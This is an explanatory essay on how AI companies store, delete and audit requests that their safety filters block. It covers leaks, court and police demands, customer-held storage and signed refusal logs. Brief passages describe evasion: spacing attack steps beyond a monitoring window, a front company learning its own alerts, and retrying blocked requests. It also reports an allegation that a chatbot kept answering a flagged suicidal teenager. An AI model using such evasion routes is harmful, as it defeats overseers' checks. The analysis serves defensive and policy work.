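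Article 5 allows longer storage for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest, provided there are safeguards, and the law does not cover information that can no longer identify anyone. Companies also state their own purpose for keeping material, which weakens the principle. A purpose such as "improving our safety systems" has no end, so a company can give itself years until a regulator challenges it. The stronger argument for quick deletion comes from what has happened to material that companies stored.

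### What a filter gathers

A thief could find sensitive chats more easily in a store of flagged chats than in a store of everyone's chats, which are mostly about homework, code and recipes. Suppose one chat in 1,000 is about suicide, and a self-harm filter catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a million chats, it would flag 800 about suicide and 999 others. Chats about suicide would then make up 44 percent of the flagged store, compared with 0.1 percent of the full one.

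The other 999 chats belong to people the filter flagged by mistake, and each chat now carries a label. A stranger who opened the student's record would see a named account, a question about a nerve poison and the word "Blocked". Anthropic may keep scores for years after it deletes the text, so the accusation could remain on record after the text that would clear the student is gone. If a company deletes text to protect its users, it should delete the label at the same time.

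Some rejected material is dangerous in itself, such as attack code or part of a toxin recipe in an answer that a filter cut off. A company that stores these fragments builds a collection of the text its filter was meant to keep from people. Blocked questions are usually less useful to an attacker than blocked answers, so a company could reasonably delete the answers sooner.

### Stores that leaked

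In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had gained access, through an outside customer service contractor, to material collected for appeals, the purpose for which the ICO accepts longer storage. The material included photos of government IDs that users had sent to dispute decisions about their age. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), about 70,000 users may have had ID photos exposed, and the intruder wanted a ransom. The intruder also obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

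Both the scale and the cause are in dispute. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, the contractor, 5CA, denied that it had handled IDs for Discord or that anyone had hacked its systems, but acknowledged that human error might have played a part.

On either account, the people whose IDs were exposed had contested a decision. To win, they had to hand over something more sensitive than whatever the platform had restricted. An AI company reviewing blocked questions would rarely need a passport, but it would receive explanations containing details such as a nurse's workplace or a patient's diagnosis. These explanations need their own deletion date. In a later age-check test, Discord said it might store what users submitted for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026).

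AI companies have also exposed data through simpler mistakes. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. Two months later the researcher Jeremiah Fowler described an unprotected database that appeared to belong to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It contained more than 90,000 files, including sexual images that seemed to show children. Neither database was a store of rejected material, and it isn't clear that a criminal copied either one, but anyone who found them could have read them.

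A shorter retention period limits how much a thief can take. If a filter blocks *b* items a day and the company deletes each after *T* days, an intruder who stays for *D* days can copy about *b* × (*T* + *D*) items. With 10,000 blocks a day, the totals are:

| Retention period | Intruder stays 1 day | Intruder stays 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 80,000 | 670,000 |
| 30 days | 310,000 | 900,000 |
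| 2 years | 7,310,000 | 7,900,000 |

Cutting the retention period from 30 days to seven would reduce the amount of material stolen in a one-day theft by about three quarters, but in a two-month theft by only about a quarter. Cutting it from two years to 30 days would greatly reduce the amount stolen in both cases. So the long retention periods for flagged material add much more to the risk than keeping material for a month instead of a week.

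### The order that stopped OpenAI's deletions

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. The newspaper wanted chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users and privacy laws required it to delete the chats, and never told her it would keep them voluntarily.

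Wang's *Order* (2025), dated May 13, required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users asked it to delete or privacy laws required it to delete. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected the appeal in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, which would make a user's wish to delete a chat a small reason to keep it.

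The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most of the API. It left out business customers with zero data retention because, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains, the company had never stored their prompts or answers. Banks and law firms that refused Anthropic's 30-day rule could cite this exemption, since a judge can suspend even a short deletion schedule but can't recover data that was never stored.

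OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The parties did not explain the exception, but European data protection law is the likely reason. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites that the news companies listed. OpenAI may therefore still hold a copy of a chat that an American user deleted in July 2025, though the company says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored data.

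Meanwhile the dispute had moved on to handing logs over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news companies 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identities, and restricting use of the material under a protective order. OpenAI (2025) noted in a December brief that the court had ordered it to give the same conversations to a second group of plaintiffs.

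Another order followed in March 2026, for 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied articles and books, so they could show what the model produced without it. A log of what the filter later blocked might interest a copyright plaintiff just as much, since each correctly blocked answer would record an attempt to reproduce protected text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

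### Police requests

Prosecutors also seek stored chats. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and some of the answers. Investigators used two of those prompts to ask OpenAI who had sent them, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant suitably narrow but expects many more, and she warns that companies that keep user data will receive demands for it.

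OpenAI's counts support her prediction. A content request, such as a search warrant, seeks prompts, answers or files, while a non-content request seeks details such as a name or payment record.

| Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

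The 2024 figures come from OpenAI's report for that period and the latest ones from its *Trust & transparency*. For late 2025, OpenAI also reported disclosing data in response to 62 of 75 content requests. Anthropic received only two content requests in the same six months, covering eight accounts. The risk to any one user is still small. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and received about one content request for every seven million of them in the first half of 2026. But content requests to OpenAI grew more than elevenfold in eighteen months.

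A "reverse" warrant requires a company to name everyone connected with a search term or a place, whereas the warrant Pfefferkorn describes started with a suspect. Police sent Google so many reverse warrants for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that courts are beginning to find these broad demands unconstitutional.

A filter's records would make a reverse warrant easy to answer. If someone died of organophosphate poisoning, police might ask an AI company for every account used to ask about such poisons that month. If the filter's log had a toxicology category, the company could take the list from there, including the student's account, instead of searching all its conversations. Keeping only hashes would not fully solve this, because a company that stored them alongside account names could still identify whoever had typed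 an exact sentence that the police already knew.

A short retention period may not protect an account's data once investigators take an interest in the account. US agencies can ask a company to preserve the data for 90 days while they obtain a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

People in private lawsuits can also ask for records, and OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for serving civil subpoenas. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report on the growing number of Americans whose private chats have become public this way. In December 2026, a federal judge refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

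### Flags as evidence against the company

A record of flags can also hurt the company that keeps it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

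These are allegations, and Raine continued to receive answers because the system flagged messages without blocking them. But the increase over several months is central to the family's case, and if OpenAI had emptied the log every 30 days, it would have shown only the end of that increase.

Raine's parents found the conversations on his phone, so deleting them from OpenAI's safety logs would not have destroyed the text. Anyone with the text can also run it through OpenAI's free moderation model, although a later version might score it differently. But a new score can't prove what the company's systems flagged at the time, which can matter a great deal when a court has to decide what the company knew. In a Florida case over a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's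 Crimes*. A stored record of whether its systems flagged a user's conversations could strengthen or weaken such a defense.

This gives a company's lawyers a reason, unrelated to users' privacy, to prefer quick deletion. It could also discourage the company from running a filter at all, since without one it would have no scores to explain.

### Images that companies must report and keep

For child sexual abuse material, US law leaves companies much less choice. Possessing such images is a crime, but an online provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) under section 2258A of the federal criminal code. Since 2024, providers have had to preserve the reported content for a year instead of 90 days, and they may keep it longer only to combat child exploitation. They must store it securely and limit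 who can see it. Providers don't have to search for abuse material, so a company with weaker filters may find less of it and have fewer duties.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. It says the reports may include the material itself and information about the user and the child, and that NCMEC forwards them to law enforcement. Because OpenAI must report these images, it exempts them from zero data retention.

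The ban on possession makes outside checks difficult. A university library or an academic auditor would risk prosecution for holding these images, even in a sealed archive like the one Bowers and colleagues propose for removed posts. But mistakes in this category do serious harm. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures as abuse, and Google reported him. Police then obtained a warrant for his account, which gave them his messages, searches and location history.

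The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. One false positive had exposed much of the father's private life to the police. But the investigator could clear him because the pictures still existed. If Google had kept only the label, the accusation would have been much harder to disprove.

### Safeguards short of deletion

People who want to keep rejected material often reply that a company can protect it without deleting it. Their safeguards work against different threats:

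| Safeguard | Theft by an outsider | Misuse by staff | Court order or warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, company holds the keys | Helps if the thief copies the files but not the keys | Helps if few staff can use the keys | No help |
| Encryption, customer holds the keys | Strong | Strong | Company can't hand over readable text, but the customer might have to |
| Restricted and logged access | Fewer logins to steal | Strong | No help |
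| Short retention period | Less to take | Less to read | Helps until an order or a preservation request arrives |
| Random sample | Less to take | Less to read | Less to hand over |

Customer-held keys offer the most protection, but OpenAI is developing that option for business customers, and the student, who has a personal account, has no keys. Restricting access does the most to stop snooping. It matters especially where a company sends reviews to outside contractors, because each contractor adds people whose logins a thief could steal.

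Sampling protects most conversations but is less protective of frequent users. The 20 million logs in the *Times* case were at most about one in 1,000 of the total. If each conversation has a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, someone with ten conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in the sample, while someone with 1,000 has a 63 percent chance.

Removing names and other private details from a sample turned out to be difficult. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the 20 million conversations. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. The news companies see the first version as obstruction, while OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". Whatever OpenAI's motives, removing every private detail can leave too little to judge, because people put such details throughout their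 chats. An audit of a filter would face the same problem, since a reviewer may recognize a question about overdoses as harmless only if they know that a nurse asked it.

Of these safeguards, only the short retention period and keeping just a sample reduce what a court or the police can obtain from a company that can read what it stores. Good encryption and strict access controls may be enough for someone who mainly fears hackers, but someone who fears a future government, for example because their state has banned abortion, has a much stronger reason to want the text deleted.

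### Whether deletion protects the company

The *Times* case also tests whether deletion helps a company avoid scrutiny. In July 2026, the *Times* and the other news companies suing OpenAI asked the court to punish it for obstruction (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations and virtually all of its API logs after the *Times* sued. They also allege that deletions continued after the May 2025 order, so that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample.

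The plaintiffs say OpenAI was meanwhile telling the court that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles, even though it had already built tools to do so. They want the judge to find that the logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically reproducing their work, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI replied in August that the news companies were trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December.

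Both OpenAI's users and its lawyers had an interest in those deletions, so the deletions alone do not reveal the company's motive. US law partly addresses this problem by letting a company follow an ordinary deletion schedule only until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. From then on, the company must preserve relevant evidence. If it destroys evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company.

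Quick deletion works much better against people who have no lawsuit, such as a student who wants a review or an auditor looking for mistakes. Neither had a legal right to the missing text, so no judge will presume that it would have hurt whoever deleted it. Deleting quickly does protect the student from thieves and the police, but it also makes the filter harder to criticize.

What else a company keeps can help show why it deletes blocked text quickly. If it deletes the text within days to protect privacy but keeps the scores for years, or trains new classifiers on the text first, users get less protection than the short retention period suggests. A published schedule that covers the text, the label and any copies is more convincing, especially if the company set it before anyone complained.

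The company could also let the student choose whether to delete a blocked question at once or keep it until an appeal is over, since the student bears most of the risk of storage and would gain most from a correction. The choice couldn't extend to the short-term security logs, because an attacker would always choose deletion.

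## The case for keeping a record without handing over the content

A reviewer needs the text of a blocked question to judge it, but a thief or a prosecutor would want that text too. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address this problem by letting business customers store their own conversations while the AI company's software scans them for misuse. A separate proposal would have AI companies log a signed entry for every refusal, with a hash in place of the text.

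### Conversations in the customer's own storage

For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's existing filters check each request on its own. Private Safety Processing adds a check that compares related requests over time, so someone has to store those requests in the meantime. Suppose a software company uses an OpenAI model to look for security flaws in its clients' systems. In the version that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the process would run roughly like this:

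1. An engineer sends a request, and the ordinary filters check it immediately.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the software company controls.
3. OpenAI's automated system reads the stored conversations together and looks for patterns, such as repeated probing of the filters or several accounts working together.
4. If it finds one, the software company receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity.
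5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The software company investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, also leaves storage to the customer and detection to the AI company. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological attacks. According to Anthropic, the flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, hold their own encryption keys and have fully automated review. Anthropic's staff could presumably still review the traffic of a customer that chose only the storage option.

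| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's servers in a version still in development in August | Customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems that Anthropic provides |
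| What reaches the AI company | Type of activity and severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| How to appeal | Customer sends OpenAI the relevant content | No procedure in the announcement |

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia comparing OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert. He also said zero data retention moves the investigative work elsewhere but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic's September plan moved some of that work too. Help Net Security warned security teams that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

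The customer can often judge an alert better than the AI provider can. A reviewer at OpenAI might not be able to tell an authorized security test from a break-in, but the manager of the engineer whose account triggered the alert could check in a few minutes. The customer can also recognize a stolen key more easily, since it knows which of its employees were working when the key was used.

But this arrangement works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive its own alerts and learn which behavior triggered them. OpenAI would at least see the category and severity and could suspend the account. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a flag, or whether it would know about the flag. Both companies limit these systems to eligible organizations, so preventing this kind of abuse depends heavily on how well they vet applicants.

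False alarms are also harder for the AI company to catch, because its staff can't read the conversation and see that it was harmless. To get its account restored, the software company might have to send OpenAI details of an unfixed flaw in a client's system. Discord's users faced a similar choice when they had to submit ID photos to contest a decision about their age. Some customers will decide that an appeal isn't worth it, and those who do appeal will mostly send conversations that help their case. OpenAI therefore can't work out from appeals how often its alerts are wrong. Customers could report only the number of alerts they had dismissed, but neither company mentions this in its announcement.

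Letting the customer hold the text also protects the organization better than the people who work there. A nurse who asks the hospital's assistant about her own drinking might prefer that a stranger at OpenAI, rather than her employer, read the question. Neither system helps the pharmacology student, who has a personal account. If the question had gone through a university's study tool, the university would hold the text, and the student would have to persuade the university to appeal.

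### What the software can read

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected that a promise to keep data from employees is not a promise to keep it from the company's systems. Software written by the AI company has to decrypt and read a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how its software would do this without giving the company access.

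Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, names some likely tools in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*: encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation. With confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. With remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying exactly which program it has loaded.

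In a typical design, the customer's key server checks that statement and releases the key only to a program the customer has approved. The program decrypts the conversations, looks for patterns, sends its signal and erases its memory. If OpenAI replaced the program with one that copied the conversations, the signed statement would change and the key server would not release the key.

The customer still has to trust the approved program, but restricting what each alert can say limits how much the program could leak. A free-text explanation could include a whole prompt. If the program can report only 20 types of activity at four levels of severity, each alert has 80 possible values and carries at most about 6.3 bits of information (log₂ 80), a little more than one letter of the alphabet.

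Every update to the classifier is a new program. The customer can inspect and approve each one, which is slow, or accept whatever OpenAI sends, which removes much of the protection. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties with these designs.

Help Net Security noted that Anthropic hadn't stated the length of its rolling window, which is how far back the software looks. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain. If so, an attacker who waited 31 days between steps would never have two steps in the window at once. The company could catch slower attacks by keeping a small summary of each account for longer, such as the account's past scores. Anthropic already does something like this. Even for customers with zero data retention, whose conversations it doesn't store, it keeps the results of its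 safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

It is also unclear whether a court could order the disclosure of logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can generally subpoena documents from people and companies outside the case, so newspapers suing OpenAI could try to subpoena its customers. But they would have to do this one customer at a time, which would be much harder than getting 20 million conversations from a single company.

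### The rollout in late 2026

OpenAI is further along than Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements to use it. The documentation also refers to a set-up guide and a technical white paper, which OpenAI had promised for September.

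OpenAI now also uses the name Private Safety Processing for its Private Retention clause, formerly called "Eyes Off". The clause doesn't mention customer-held keys, and its exception for legally required human review suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs. For some functions, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. The sample could help OpenAI find harmful requests that its filters missed, but normally only another classifier would check the sample.

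Anthropic's system was still mostly a plan. The company's help page already covered Claude Fable 5.2 but described the rollout in the future tense. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero data retention under an interim arrangement that lasts through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS describes customer-held keys and customer-owned storage as planned features.

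If those features aren't ready in January, organizations that insisted on zero retention will have their conversations stored for a month. AWS doesn't share the stored conversations with the model's developer, so a bank that already keeps its records on AWS may not mind much, but a law firm whose clients haven't approved any other storage may have to stop using the model.

### A signed entry for every refusal

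Regulators and other outsiders still can't see what happened under either company's system. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log that would let them check some of it, using SCITT, an existing architecture for signed records. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Its main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI claimed that its moderation systems were working. Outsiders couldn't check whether Grok was refusing anything.

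Under the draft, when the student's question arrives, the AI company writes an ATTEMPT entry before any safety check begins. The entry contains an ID, the time, the type of input and a hash of the prompt, and the company must not store the prompt itself there. Once the system has handled the request, the company writes exactly one outcome, which refers back to the ATTEMPT by its ID:

- DENY, if the system refused the request.
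- GENERATE, if it produced an answer.
- ERROR, if something broke before it could do either.

The company signs each entry and registers it with a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that the entry is there. The company logs an ATTEMPT before it checks the request, so a missing outcome leaves a visible gap. If it logged requests only after checking them, it could leave out the embarrassing ones without a trace.

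An auditor can then check that attempts = denials + generations + errors. Suppose the log for one day contains 1,000 attempts, 940 generations, 50 denials and 5 errors. The outcomes add up to 995, so five attempts have no recorded outcome. The system may still have been working on them at midnight, a human reviewer may not have decided yet, the logging may have failed, or the company may have hidden what happened. The log can't show which, but the auditor has five IDs to ask about.

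The totals can also match by accident if one attempt has two outcomes and another has none, so the auditor has to match the entries by ID.

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out tampering. Suppose the five late requests all end in answers, giving 945 + 50 + 5 = 1,000. Before an audit, the company removes 30 denials and the matching attempts from its own copy of the log. The remaining entries still balance, because 945 + 20 + 5 = 970, but the refusal rate has dropped from 5 percent to about 2 percent. The auditor could catch this by comparing the company's copy with the transparency service's, which would still have the 60 deleted entries. That works only if the company registered those entries and the service isn't helping to hide them.

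If the company never writes an ATTEMPT, the log contains no trace of the request. Kamimura acknowledges this and notes that even special hardware would not by itself prove that a company had logged every request. Auditors could send test requests and look for them in the log. If the company omitted 1 percent of requests at random, 200 test requests would have about an 87 percent chance of revealing at least one omission. A company that omitted only requests from certain customers or on certain topics could easily pass.

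### Problems the draft leaves open

The categories don't fit every AI service. When a filter on Claude Fable blocks a question and Claude Opus answers it, the request is both denied and answered, but the draft allows only one outcome per attempt. Unless the company logs a second attempt for Opus, either the block or the answer will be missing from the count. A model that writes "I can't help with that" has both generated text and refused. One company could log this as a generation and another as a refusal, so they could report very different refusal rates for identical behavior. The draft leaves the refused actions of AI agents to a companion document.

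A DENY entry can include a category and a score, and the ATTEMPT can identify the policy, but all three are optional. There is no standard field for the threshold or the classifier version, though a company may add its own. Without the threshold and version, the student's score of 0.62 would mean little to someone reading the entry in 2028.

Guessing short prompts from their hashes would also be quick. A good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, enough to test ten million likely questions almost instantly. Kamimura suggests restricting access to the log, limiting the rate of queries and deleting entries after a time.

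A stronger protection would be to add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it and give that number only to the user. An outsider who guessed "Why does atropine relieve organophosphate poisoning?" could not check the guess without the number. The user, who would have both the question and the number, could still prove that the question was the one in the log. A user who lost the number could no longer do so.

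The log would have helped only partly with Grok. It could have shown how many requests the system refused, but a GENERATE entry doesn't show whether an image is harmful. Someone who found a harmful image could hash it and look for a match in the log, but only if xAI had recorded the optional output hash and nobody had cropped or resaved the file.

The draft is also far from adoption. It is one person's submission and expires in April 2027. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and his organization's demonstration software has not been assessed against the draft. No court, regulator or auditor has accepted these records as evidence.

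### Judging an old refusal again

As Kamimura points out, a signed entry shows that a company claimed to have refused something and when, but not that the refusal was correct. Suppose the company rewrites its biology policy in 2027 to allow exam questions. The log still contains the 50 denials from that day, and anyone who kept a copy of a question can prove that it was among them. But nobody can tell from the hashes how many of the 50 were exam questions, so someone must still have the text to apply the new policy to them.

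| What survives | Counting blocks | Proving what the filter blocked | Appealing | Re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with its context | Yes | Yes, if nobody could have altered it | Yes | Yes |
| Score, threshold and versions | Yes | No | Can show only that the case was close | Only for a new threshold on the same classifier |
| Category | Yes, by topic | No | No | No |
| Signed hash | Yes | Yes, for someone who has the exact text | Only with the text | Only with the text |
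| Customer-held copy | Yes, by the customer | Only with a hash or signature to check it against | Yes, if the customer shares it | Yes, if the customer allows it |

The records that take the least effort to keep are useful for little besides counting. Category counts and summaries from a tool such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by topic, can't show whether a rise in blocks came from filter errors.

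A customer-held copy and a signed hash make up for each other's weaknesses. A customer could edit its copy before an appeal, for example by deleting a sentence about putting the poison in someone's food. If the AI company has kept a hash of the original, it can hash the submitted text and compare the two hashes. A university could therefore keep the student's question while the AI company kept only the signed entry, and a thief who broke in there would get no readable text. The hash would have to cover everything the filter read, including earlier messages and files. If it covered only the last message, the university could submit an innocent question and leave out the alarming conversation before it.

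If customers keep the records, an AI company could also have old blocks re-scored without seeing their content. Software that already scans stored conversations for attacks could run a new classifier over the blocked items and report only how many it checked and how many would now pass. If it checked 50 and 12 would now pass, the company would learn that the new policy reverses 24 percent of those decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention this use in their announcements. Customers would also have to agree to keep blocked items for longer than 30 days, which is far too short for a policy that changes after a year.

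For a personal account, the company could accompany each block with a signed receipt containing the hash, the policy version, the classifier version and the score. The student could save it with the question and ask for a new decision in 2028, even if the company had long since deleted the text. Most people would never save the receipt, so these appeals, like donated chats, would not show how often the filter was wrong.

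## What rejections can and cannot show about a filter's errors

A company that keeps only the requests its filter blocked can measure how often it blocks people by mistake, since those requests include false positives such as the pharmacology student's question about atropine. It cannot measure how often it helps someone dangerous, because false negatives, such as a request for nerve agent instructions that the filter failed to recognize, were never stored.

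### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in a week, of which 500 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 475 | 9,995 | 10,470 |
| Passed | 25 | 989,505 | 989,530 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, here 475 / 10,470, or about 4.5 percent. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, here 475 / 500, or 95 percent.

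This filter handles 99 percent of all requests correctly, yet about 21 of every 22 requests it blocks are harmless. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. If 5,000 of the million requests were harmful and the filter's error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise to about 32 percent. So when a company reports higher precision, the reason may be that attackers are sending a larger share of the requests, even if the filter is no better than before.

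Precision is easy to estimate from a store of rejections. Reviewers who read 400 randomly chosen blocked requests would find about 18 harmful ones, and their estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of the truth. If the company also knows how many requests it received, it can work out that it blocks about 1 percent of harmless requests, without having kept the text of requests that passed. It can also sort the mistakes by topic. If 150 of the 382 harmless requests in the sample came from pharmacology students, the toxicology rules would be the obvious ones to review first.

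The same store cannot be used to estimate recall, because the 25 misses are among the 989,530 requests that passed, about one in 40,000. If the chatbot had instead received 950 harmful requests and the filter had missed 475 of them, recall would be only 50 percent. But the filter could still have blocked exactly the same 10,470 requests, leaving an identical store.

Reading passed requests at random doesn't help much either. A sample of 400 would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of the 25 misses. Reviewers would have to read about 112,000 requests to raise that chance to 95 percent.

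### Cases nobody checked

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A decision determines which cases anyone checks afterwards, so the checked cases don't represent the rest. Medical researchers call one form of it verification bias. Suppose doctors order a biopsy for everyone who screens positive for cancer and for no one else. They learn how many of the positive results were wrong, but not how many cancers the screening missed. If they calculated recall from the biopsied patients alone, they would get 100 percent, because the screening would have found every cancer they knew about. A company that calculated recall from its filter's rejections alone would get 100 percent for the same reason.

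Doctors can wait to see which of the other patients become ill, but AI companies may never learn what a user did with an answer.

A bank can see whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. Reject inference is a family of methods for estimating this. In a simple version, the bank fits a statistical model to data on its borrowers and uses it to predict whether rejected applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories would have repaid.

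The prediction is reliable only if the bank's records include everything that influenced the original decision. If a loan officer turned people down because their documents looked forged, but never recorded the suspicion, those applicants were riskier than they appear on file, and the model will overestimate their chance of repaying. Some lenders therefore also check whether the people they rejected repaid loans from other banks.

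AI filters have a version of the lender's gap. Reviewers can judge a blocked question from its text, but they don't see what the user would have done with the answer. Falling back to another model can partly fill this gap. When Claude Opus answers a question that the filter on Claude Fable blocked, the conversation continues, and the user's next message may be about an exam or about where to buy the poison. Either message would be evidence of the user's purpose, which a company doesn't get if it refuses outright.

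### Letting some blocked cases through

Payment firms can estimate by experiment how often their fraud filters reject genuine purchases. Suppose a firm's filter rejects 10,000 purchases in a month, but the firm lets a random 5 percent of them go ahead. Over the following weeks, cardholders dispute 150 of these 500 purchases as fraudulent, and the other 350 turn out to be genuine. Each rejected purchase had a 5 percent chance of selection, so each selected purchase represents 1 / 0.05 = 20 rejected ones. The firm can estimate that its filter caught about 3,000 frauds and wrongly stopped about 7,000 genuine purchases.

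The firm can also vary the share it lets through by how suspicious a purchase looks. It might let through 20 percent of the borderline purchases, each counting for 5, and only 1 percent of the most suspicious, each counting for 100. This limits its losses but makes the estimate less reliable, because one extra fraud among the most suspicious purchases it let through would add 100.

If the chatbot company let through 5 percent of its blocked requests, about 524 more people would get an answer, and about 24 of their requests would be harmful. Since the filter already misses 25 harmful requests by accident, the experiment would nearly double the number that succeed. An attacker could also exploit it by resending a blocked request. With a 5 percent chance per try, at least one of 20 tries would succeed about 64 percent of the time, unless the company made the random choice once for each account.

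The payment firm can cap the size of the purchases it lets through and refund the victims, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. The company would also learn little from the experiment, because it would have no equivalent of a disputed charge. Random release might be reasonable for a filter against swearing, but for biology or hacking it would cause the harm that the filter exists to prevent.

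### Looking for misses without releasing anything

Reviewers can judge most blocked requests by reading them. If the danger depends on the model's answer, the company can generate that answer in a closed system and show it to a few biosecurity experts instead of the user. For questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, several experts could vote separately, and the company could record how often they disagree. These methods help identify wrongful blocks, but someone has to examine requests that passed to find the harmful ones the filter missed.

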